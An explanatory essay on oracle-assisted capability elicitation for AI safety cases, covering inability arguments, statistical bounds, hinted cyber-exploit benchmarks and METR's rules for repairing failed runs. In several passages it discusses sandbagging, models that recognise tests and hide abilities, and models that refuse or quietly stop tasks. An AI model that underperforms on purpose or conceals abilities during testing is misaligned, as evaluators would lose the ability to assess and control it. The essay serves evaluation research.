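# Tests that give an AI model extra help, and what they prove about what it cannot do

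## Why extra help in a test can strengthen a claim of inability

Before a new AI model is released, developers and outside evaluators test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The results often feed into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI did. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

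An inability argument is a kind of safety case based on the model being unable to cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. If that is true, nobody has to prove that the safeguards work. But a model can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not manage to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a trained model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or other means, and evaluators can rarely be sure that they have done enough of it.

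Some evaluators therefore give the model more help than any real user could, such as hints, corrections, worked answers, and even edits to its internal state. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it would fail for an attacker. If it succeeds only with the help, the test does not show that it would be useful to an attacker. Both inferences depend on conditions that are easy to miss.

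### The inability argument, step by step

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave the argument its standard form. They sorted safety arguments into four families: the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), outside measures would stop it (control), it would not do so even though it could (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Of the four, inability arguments must hold across the widest range of settings, even if the model ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or if the developer published it for anyone to download and modify.

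Joshua Clymer, the first author of that report, later reduced capability testing to four steps in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Evaluators name a measure of harm, build a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the result to the harm. *Safety Cases* gives an example in which the harm is terrorists using a model to develop a bioweapon. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how terrorists might do this, and one plausible way is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the team uses a proxy task, a set of questions about bioweapon development with a pass mark of 50% accuracy. The questions are safe, gradable, and easy enough that a model that fails them could not give the detailed instructions either. The evaluators then try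 to get the model to pass, and if its score stays below 50%, they infer that terrorists would not get usable instructions from it.

Each step depends on an assumption. The red team must have thought of the routes that matter, the proxy must be a real prerequisite for the harm, and the model must stay incapable for as long as people use it, including after any modification. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that the tests must cover every relevant capability and be realistic enough to predict behaviour in use. They wrote that developers then relied mainly on inability arguments, and they expected those arguments to become harder to make as models improved. Clymer and his co-authors also rated the approach weak on scalability.

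The model gets extra help at the elicitation step, where Balesni and his co-authors ask for performance close to the model's ceiling or a known way to extrapolate to it. They combine the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages), repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) on correct solutions wherever these exist. A real attacker could copy some of these methods, but others require someone who already knows the answer.

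### What counts as help

A deployable elicitation method is one that the actor in the threat model could carry out with their access, knowledge and money. Oracle-assisted elicitation uses information, selection or repair that neither the real user nor the model itself would have. An oracle here is a source of right answers, used without asking where they come from.

The simplest form of extra help is a hint, such as the name of the file that contains the vulnerability. Evaluators may also fix the model's mistakes and let it continue. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents (2026)* gives them reason to do so. It gathers evidence that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent tests, and that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because the models refused or stopped trying without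 saying so. An attacker would also fix a broken tool, but telling the model that its third step was wrong is oracle help if only the author of the task could know that.

A third form of help is selection, in which the model makes many attempts and testers use an answer key to pick out the right one, if there is one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the result as what the model could reach "given a verifier it will not have", in contrast to the single answer that a user without a key has to settle for. Whether a real user could select this way again depends on the domain. Someone attacking a server finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, so they can try a hundred times and keep the success, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may learn nothing for weeks, and then not know which step was wrong.

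Labelled training data is also help, since experts who can already do the task have to write the demonstrations. The most invasive help changes the network's internal computations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models that underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) during an honest run, then set the same activations to the recorded values when the model was holding back. An evaluator needs an honest run to copy from, which no ordinary user has.

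"Oracle-assisted elicitation" is a descriptive label for this family of methods, not a standard term, and similar phrases can have other meanings. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) uses "oracle elicitation setting" for a prompt that includes the relevant passages from a product manual. That setting was unrelated to safety and was used to see whether a model's errors come from poor recall or poor reasoning.

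### From a failed test to a bound

Write D for the set of deployable methods, O for the set of assisted methods, and s(m) for the model's success rate under method m. An evaluator who holds extra information can always leave it unused, so everything in D is also in O. The best member of a set cannot beat the best member of a larger set that contains it:

max of s over D ≤ max of s over O

If evaluators could find the best assisted method, its score would be an upper limit on what any real user could achieve. In practice they try only a handful of methods. Neither the best score from that handful nor the best deployable score can exceed the maximum over O, but either could be the higher of the two. Suppose that fine-tuning on fifty expert demonstrations brings a model to 10%, while scaffolding that nobody tried would bring it to 30%. The inequality still holds, because the maximum over O is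 at least 30%, but the 10% that the evaluators measured is not an upper limit on what users could achieve.

The dominance condition closes the gap by requiring that the assisted test evaluators ran be at least as strong as every deployable method it stands in for. This doesn't follow from set theory, so evaluators have to argue for it case by case. One way is to start from the best known deployable setup, add the help, and check that it doesn't make the model worse at tasks it can already do. Another is to compare methods directly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, following the engineering rule that a structure should be tested under loads at least as heavy as it will bear in use. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks generally recovered at least as much suppressed ability as prompt attacks held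 out for comparison. This is decent empirical support for dominance in the models they tested, but it doesn't guarantee dominance in other models.

Extra help can also fail to make a test at least as easy as the unaided task. Evaluators sometimes break a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one, so that it doesn't have to get that far by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one such test, in which two models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones and the original evaluators put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. The prepared states may not resemble the ones an agent would reach on its own, and earlier work had found that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the true end-to-end rate. A conservative bound should overstate the dangerous ability if it errs at all, so a bound that errs on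 the low side is not conservative.

Even where dominance holds, the size of the bound depends on arithmetic that varies a good deal from one kind of help to another.

Suppose a model fails 60 independent assisted attempts at a task. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. So with 95% confidence, the assisted success rate is below about 4.9%. Under the dominance condition, the same limit applies to every deployable method that the test stands in for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of calculation to a 1983 result in medical statistics and calculates that lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a success.

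Sixty attempts through the same faulty tool are not independent, so they come closer to one observation than to sixty. Kaur makes a stronger version of this point about models that recognise a test. If such a model settles on one policy as soon as it infers that it is being evaluated, further trials add little, because every result depends on that one decision. The 4.9% figure is also a rate per attempt. At that rate, a user who could try 100 times and recognise a success would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so the clean record offers little reassurance against a patient attacker.

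Suppose the model succeeds only after the evaluator gives it a hint, which is one of 2^b possible messages. A user who does not know the right message can pick one at random. The guess is correct with probability 2^−b, and the model then does as well as it did in the test. Guessing therefore achieves at least 2^−b of the assisted success rate. For example, with a 3-bit hint (eight possible messages) and an assisted success rate of 40%, the unaided user succeeds at least 40% ÷ 8 = 5% of the time.

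The reasoning assumes that the user knows the list of possible messages. If they can also tell when the model has succeeded, and failures do little harm, they can try all eight and recover the full 40%. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) contains a theorem with the same structure: M yes-or-no facts identify the one correct candidate among 2^M with certainty, while a blind guess is right once in 2^M times, and checking candidates one by one raises the odds only in proportion to the number checked. If a 20-bit hint gave the same 40% success rate, a user guessing the hint would succeed less than once in two million attempts, and a hint that long may well contain much of the answer.

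If a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question eight times at random, and an answer key counts the question as solved when any attempt is right, the chance of solving it is 1 − (3/4)^8, or about 90%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. Averaging this over a set of tasks gives pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 90% is a true ceiling on the model's unaided accuracy, but it is useless because, with this much help, even a model that knows no biology would score well above the 50% pass mark in the bioweapon illustration.

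Kaur's paper gives a general explanation of what went wrong. The evidence in a null result depends on the gap between how often a procedure succeeds on a capable model and how often it succeeds on an incapable one. When both rates are 90%, a failure provides no evidence. When they are 90% and 10%, a single failure provides 3.17 bits. A passive benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much. More help can therefore weaken a test, because help that lets any model succeed leaves the test unable to distinguish capable models from incapable ones. The usual remedy is to ask for open-ended answers, where a blind guess is almost never right.

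### Three outcomes

An evaluator who runs the same task with and without help can end up in one of three places.

| Outcome | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails even with help | Inability on this task, for every deployable method that the help dominates, up to the statistical limit of the test | Routes the red team missed; methods that people invent later; deliberate underperformance that the help did not remove |
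| The model succeeds only with help | Neither inability nor danger to the public | How much the help contributed, and whether a real actor could guess, buy or replace it |
| The model succeeds without help | The ability exists, at least on the proxy task | Whether success on the proxy gives a real attacker anything they could not get elsewhere |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. A developer who wanted to argue inability can't use this result as evidence, and would need to run another test, perhaps a better-designed one, or argue instead that safeguards work. The result also gives little support to a critic who wants to call the model dangerous, unless the help was slight. In the 3-bit example, the model got so little help that its success should worry people almost as much as an unaided one. If it had received a page of expert corrections, it would be unclear whether the expert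 or the model did the work.

Success on a proxy also proves less than failure does. Evaluators deliberately make proxies easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the proxy can be expected to fail the task too. A model that passes the proxy may still fail the task, just as many people can answer questions about a pathogen but could not grow it.

### Access decides what is deployable

Whether a technique counts as extra help depends on the attacker as well as the technique. If a company offers a model only through a chat window, outsiders can write prompts and build software around it, but they cannot retrain it. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model on correct solutions therefore gives it help that outsiders could not. Once the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public or stolen, anyone with the skill and a moderate amount of computing power can fine-tune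 it, so the same test only matches what an attacker could do. The correct solutions may still count as extra help if they come from experts whom the attacker could not hire.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if a safety case relies on evaluators having tools that attackers lack, those tools must stay out of attackers' hands, which requires preventing theft of the weights. They doubted that AI companies could stop a determined state from stealing them. Some inability arguments therefore also rely on a safeguard. A strict inability argument claims that the model is harmless even if anyone can download it, whereas a developer who treats fine-tuning as out of the attacker's reach assumes that the weights will stay secure. That assumption may be reasonable, but the safety case should state and defend it.

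### Bounding a person and bounding the model

In a post for Redwood Research, Clymer distinguishes the case discussed so far, a person using a chatbot, from one in which the model itself is the worry. *Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting, modifying or building on a model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use triggered dangerous behaviour that it had not shown in tests. In both cases the evaluator replaces the untrusted party with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. The dominance condition applies the same idea to methods instead of adversaries.

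Clymer thinks it is fairly simple to check whether a red team can match human attackers by comparing their labour and skill, as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing, and its members are probably better at it. The whole open-source community is far more capable than the red team, but the red team can also use what that community publishes, so it keeps pace with the terrorists.

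No such headcount is possible for the model. Evaluators usually prompt a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune the model for the specific dangerous task. Fine-tuning on demonstrations should remove a simple habit of holding back. It can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The most relevant to oracle help is that models may do better with strategies that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, and reasoned in enormous branching chains. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it perform worse.

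Balesni and colleagues give a cleaner example. A model can solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation, and the evaluators fine-tune it on worked derivations. If the model was much stronger at simulation, the training has steered it away from its best method. The original model could then score higher than the fine-tuned one, so the dominance condition fails even though every demonstration was correct.

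Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the model for results and leaves the method open. But there may be too many strategies to search, and the model could avoid trying the promising ones. For similar reasons, Clymer and colleagues had treated a failure under reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of inability than a failure under supervised fine-tuning. Correct answers written by people therefore seem to be good help when the concern is that a person will misuse the model, but their value is much less certain when the concern is that the model will act for itself.

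### Can any test set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but they say failure proves little, because the model might succeed with more training or better scaffolding. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance the model can give. In the paper's main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, one class of vulnerability, on a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

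More recent work makes the point just as strongly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and says that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about worst cases. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model able to draw every distinction its examiner draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. On this account, behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, however hard testers press it. The result concerns only behaviour, which is one reason to use kinds of help that reach inside the network.

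The best reply is to give up the claim that a model could never do something under any future technique, and to defend a narrower one. People deciding whether to release a model only need to know what identifiable people could do with it, through a particular kind of access, over the next few months. Clymer proposes bounding the risk for a fixed deployment and rerunning the tests as scaffolding and training methods improve. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, plus a further allowance for additional training. Once the buffer runs out, the developer has to write a new case. *Safety Cases* adds a way to measure how far a model is from succeeding at a task, by testing it on easier versions to see how easy they must be before it begins to succeed.

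On misuse, Barnett and Thiergart are closer to this reply than their headline suggests. They accept that for human attackers, only the abilities that humans can elicit matter, and that evaluators could in principle assess the risk if they were reliably better than attackers at finding those abilities. They also say that tools only evaluators have, such as fine-tuning and models without safety training, could make the claim easier to justify. But they deny that the evaluations of their day met that standard.

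The reply works only if the margin is wide enough for surprises, and the Naptime episode suggests how wide that can be. One scaffold multiplied a success rate by fourteen with no change to the model, and a margin based on steady past progress would not have covered that increase. The developer must also be able to withdraw or restrict the model after a bad retest. That is not possible once the weights are published, and Clymer himself doubts that any developer could build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". If a model hides an ability in every test, a margin and scheduled retests are no use unless the help given in the test can overcome the hiding.

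## Tests that hand the model part of the answer

To measure how much a hint helps, evaluators run a task with and without a fact that the solver would normally have to find, then compare the scores. Cybersecurity suits this design because evaluators can reveal facts separately, such as the type of flaw in a program and its location in the code, and because a computer can usually check whether an attack worked.

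### With and without the flaw description

The best-known comparison is now dated, since it used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws that were already public but that many systems had not yet patched. Fourteen came from the CVE database, the public register of known software flaws. The model worked through a 91-line agent program with a web browser, a terminal and a code interpreter. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when it had their public descriptions and 7% when it did not. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

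Those percentages represent 13 and one of the 15 flaws. The 87% is a pass@5 figure, which counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time on average. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that postdated its training data, so memory doesn't explain the high score. The low score is imprecise. If the 15 were a random sample of such flaws, one success would be compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

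Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, and it exploited only one of those five. If the description had only saved it the search, its 87% success rate with the description would imply about four exploits. However, GPT-4 may have identified each flaw in only one of its five attempts, and at a 40% success rate per attempt, the expected number is two. The sample is too small to tell how much the description helped by identifying the flaw and how much by providing other details.

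The agent program also held GPT-4 back. Without a description, GPT-4 typically chose one type of attack and never tried another. Fang and colleagues thought a better program could fix this. The 7% is therefore the score of one simple setup, and GPT-4 might have scored higher without a description if the program had been better.

### From one hint to a scale of hints

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which players exploit a purpose-built system to retrieve a secret string. Models of the time could not solve many of the tasks, so the designers added subtasks that break a long problem into intermediate goals. The subtasks give the agent a plan, whereas an unguided agent has to work out for itself what to do next. The usual leaderboard score, as defined in LLM Stats' *CyBench*, comes from unguided runs.

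The strongest models no longer need the plan. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 12.5% in 2024. A *Cybench* summary on a personal website reproduces later results from the AI company Anthropic, which runs 35 of the tasks and reports the success rate of single attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%. Guidance cannot raise the score of a model that already solves every task alone, so comparing results with and without it is informative only for weaker models.

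*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built a finer scale from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the program before the patch but not after it, which shows that it has reproduced that flaw. Each level gives the agent the information from the level before and adds more.

| Level | What the agent gets | When an attacker would have it |
|---|---|---|
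| 0 | The unpatched source code | At any time, if the software is open source |
| 1 | A description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words | Once someone publishes an advisory |
| 2 | A record of where in the code the crash happened | Once someone publishes a full technical report |
| 3 | The patch and the patched code | Once the fix is out, against systems that have not installed it |

An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and many more at levels 2 and 3. Newer models do far better with the same short description. A *CyberGym* summary on the same website lists Anthropic's level 1 results as 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

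The description multiplied GPT-4.1's score by 2.7, whereas in the GPT-4 study it multiplied the score by 13. The gap between scores with and without the description depends on the model, its tools and the tasks. It may be small because a strong model finds the flaw anyway or because a weak one can't use the description. The nine models that scored zero with the description in the GPT-4 study presumably had no gap. An argument that a model can't do a task should therefore rest on its score with help, regardless of the size of the gap.

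A hint also can't make up for weak elicitation in the rest of the test. On a 300-task subset at level 1, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% by increasing its reasoning effort, which any user can do. The description improved GPT-4.1's score by about the same factor. An evaluator who supplied the description but left reasoning effort at the minimum might measure less than an attacker could get with full reasoning effort and no description, in which case the test would fail the dominance condition.

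The level 0 score credits a model only for finding the chosen flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds any flaw an attacker could use. When Wang and colleagues dropped the target and let agents search the current versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven flaws that nobody had reported, and GPT-5 found 22. A developer would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-4.1's level 0 score of 3.5% that it could not discover flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, covers the whole sequence from discovery to patch for 920 flaws in 139 projects.

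### Hints that an attacker already has

GPT-4's 87% score with published flaw descriptions was the realistic one for attacks on servers that their owners have not patched, because any attacker can read and use those descriptions. The 7% score without them applies to someone looking for a flaw that nobody has disclosed. No one has written a description of such a flaw yet, so supplying one would be oracle help. Quoting 7% therefore understates the danger to unpatched systems, and quoting 87% overstates what GPT-4 could do against software with no known flaws.

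The location of an unknown flaw is much harder to get. The median codebase in *CyberGym* has 387,491 lines, so a hint that identifies a single line carries about 19 bits. For a hint that long, the guessing bound guarantees an unaided user almost no chance of success. But an attacker may have a separate tool that searches for flaws, or may be skilled enough to find one themselves and want help only with the exploit. A safety case that assumes attackers can't get the location has to rule out these attackers too.

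Real attackers can also gain access to hints over time. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, a practice Wang and colleagues describe as routine. A level 3 test for a flaw can therefore be oracle-assisted before the patch is released and realistic afterward, even if the test and the model stay the same.

### Coaching during the run

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In every condition, the agent gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so even the basic condition is a hinted test. Agents are scored on how far they get through five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model gets three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, and the best result counts.

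In the coached condition, software reminds the model to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate when it has used 75% of its turns, and to continue if it stops early. The reminders contain nothing about the flaw, and an attacker could easily write them, so this coaching is ordinary elicitation. The results show how many of the 41 flaws each model took to at least the middle tier, and how many it took to the top.

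| Model | Middle tier, uncoached | Middle tier, coached | Top tier, uncoached | Top tier, coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
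| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 a good deal and halved Gemini's score. Connection failures may explain part of Gemini's drop, because they ended about three times as many runs early with coaching as without it. Still, an evaluator who assumed that help can't hurt and tested Gemini only with coaching would have underestimated it. Lee and Brumley keep the conditions separate because a coached score depends on both a model's skill at exploitation and its willingness to follow instructions given halfway through a task.

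Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached the top tier on 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that the model reached the top tier on 21 flaws when they combined both conditions. These totals imply that it succeeded on 13 flaws in both conditions, five only without coaching and three only with it. With three runs per condition, chance could account for much of the difference between conditions. Evaluators should run both conditions and use the higher result for each flaw, while allowing for the fact that the combined figure also rests on twice as many attempts.

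GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to reach the top tier, and it did so on one flaw while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. (Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, count two flaws for a model in proprietary software.) GPT-5.5's result required no special knowledge, only a product that attackers could also use.

These scores were out of date within months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards. These are overall percentages from a developer's own report, so they can't be converted directly into the counts in the table.

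OpenAI also worried that the models might have seen these old flaws in training, which would act as a hint that evaluators can neither see nor withhold. It built a version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop in scores. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In 2024, Fang and colleagues called it fortunate that GPT-4 needed the public description to do well, but that reassurance no longer applies to the strongest models.

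### Supplying the knowledge that the model lacks

In all these tests, the hint replaces part of the work. Help can also supply what a developer says is missing, and then the result is evidence about a different claim.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted models that anyone could download but that lacked the dangerous knowledge. They tested the models on questions about safe stand-in topics in biology. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much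 better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book test the models saw only the question, while in the open-book test they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test.

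Passing an open-book test doesn't refute the claim that a model lacks the knowledge, because the test measures whether the model can read and use what someone gives it. A person who has never studied virology can copy a fact out of a paragraph about viruses without having known it beforehand. A closed-book test measures what the model knows, so a developer who claims only that the model lacks certain facts can accept both a failure on that test and a success on the open-book one.

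Success with the abstracts supplied does refute the broader claim that the model would be no use to someone who has the papers. Many attackers could give a model the same help, because published abstracts are available to anyone and an agent with a search tool can fetch them by itself. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with such a search tool could use it directly, which limits what the model contributes. Their argument is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, but less so when the hard part is finding and combining material from hundreds of papers, which their test did not measure.

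A failure on the open-book test would be more informative, because it would mean the model could not use the knowledge even with the text in front of it. Some models did fail, after O'Brien and colleagues had given them an additional safeguard called circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with the open book. The safeguard had suppressed a recoverable ability, so for a model that anyone can download and retrain, the original failure did not establish inability. If a model still failed after serious fine-tuning, with the right passage in the prompt, a developer could argue that search tools and borrowed papers would not enable it to succeed either.

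## METR: which failures an evaluator may repair

When a run fails, evaluators often have to decide from its record whether the model couldn't do the task or failed only because of something trivial, such as a badly formatted command. This decision is harder than choosing a hint before the run begins. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published guidelines for making it.

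METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to make all of those improvements themselves. Ordinary users, or people who steal the model, may later get better performance from it than the test team did. A developer could also train a model to fail a test's specific tasks while it keeps most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

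Evaluators start with ordinary elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffolding they have, and use whichever version scores highest. They look at the remaining failures only after doing this.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

The procedure uses two sets of tasks. On the development set, evaluators can study failures and improve the model or its software for as long as they like. On the test set, which produces the score, METR lets them repair only some kinds of failure.

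| Failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix or patch every one | Patch the failure and continue, fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to train the model or improve its software | The failure stands |
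| Tradeoff: an easy fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Find a reasonable general fix, or decide to patch this type of failure wherever it occurs | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise the failure stands |

Development can stop once evaluators have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can also stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes. METR also lets them decide during development to patch a type of real failure, as long as they do so on both sets.

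METR always counts bugs in the task or the software as spurious failures. For bad habits of the model, its test is whether an attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task, could spot and correct the mistake. It should also be possible to train GPT-4 to recognise examples of the mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard a task is, a little training could remove the habit. If it overestimates the difficulty just as often, the problem is poor judgement, which is a real failure.

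METR draws a similar line for missing knowledge. Evaluators may supply a fact, such as today's date or how the tools work, if they could put the same text in the prompt for every task. If the model fails because it lacks a fact or hint that matters only for one task, the failure is real, and evaluators may not supply that information on the test set. This rule excludes most of the help described in the previous section. For example, a CyberGym agent could get instructions for its debugging tool but not the location of the flaw.

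The method is therefore conservative but only partly oracle-assisted. An attacker could make most of the permitted repairs, because they require neither an expert nor an answer key. But evaluators use the answer key to decide where to look, since they review the runs that fell short of the top score. If a model submits a wrong answer without checking it, and an evaluator sends it back to check, the interruption reveals that something is wrong. A user without the key would have to give the same reminder on every run, including those where the first answer was right. Counting a run as a success is even more generous, because the model may have gone on to fail for some other reason.

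### Ten failed runs

Suppose a model attempts 20 test tasks once each, succeeds at ten and fails at ten. The evaluators sort the failures as follows.

| Run | What went wrong | Class | Treatment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software cut off the instructions | Spurious | Fix and rerun | Success |
| 2 | The model refused on ethical grounds | Spurious | Count as a success | Success |
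| 3 | It submitted early with most of its budget left | Spurious | Tell it to check, then continue | Failure: it misunderstood the method |
| 4 | It waited for a person to approve its plan | Spurious | Tell it to proceed, then continue | Success |
| 5 | The test computer crashed | Spurious | Rerun | Success |
| 6 | It checked every step and ran out of budget | Tradeoff, with an earlier decision to patch | Tell it to check less, then rerun | Success |
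| 7 | The browser misread an unusual website | Tradeoff, with a general fix that did not work here | None | Failure |
| 8 | It misunderstood a statistical concept | Real | None | Failure |
| 9 | It lacked a fact specific to the task | Real | None | Failure |
| 10 | It forgot a result from earlier in the run | Real | None | Failure |

The score rises from 10 out of 20 (50%) to 15 out of 20 (75%). If the evaluators had let the failure in run 6 stand, the score would be 70%. If they had counted run 3 as a success without continuing it, the score would be 80%. The guidelines allow all three results, so a developer whose safety case depends on a score below 75% needs to settle these choices in advance.

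### From a score to a safety margin

METR's example protocol for autonomy risks, which accompanied the guidelines, turns such scores into a single measure of how long a task the model can handle. Its tasks fall into levels, and tasks at level L take a skilled person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Evaluators average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get a total L, and convert the total into hours:

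H = 4^L ÷ 60

In one of METR's illustrations, a model scores 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the rest. The total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

Because L is an exponent, repairs multiply the horizon, H. If the 20 invented runs all belonged to one level, raising the success rate by 25 percentage points would add 0.25 to L and multiply H by 4^0.25, or about 1.41, so a horizon of 45 minutes would become 64 minutes. METR gave a provisional threshold of one hour, which it called very conservative. It thought a model with a horizon below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold scale-up. The repairs would move this model from below the threshold to above it.

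METR also sets two more requirements for anyone arguing that a model falls below a threshold. If the argument requires 95% confidence and the confidence interval includes the threshold, evaluators must either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for early stopping. They must also raise the score to allow for improvements that may come later, by an amount that depends on the decision. Publishing the weights, for example, calls for a larger increase.

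To estimate a suitable allowance, METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. With the same simple software, the raw model, before OpenAI's further training, succeeded on 5% and the June 2023 release on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts to the release. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. Together these changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

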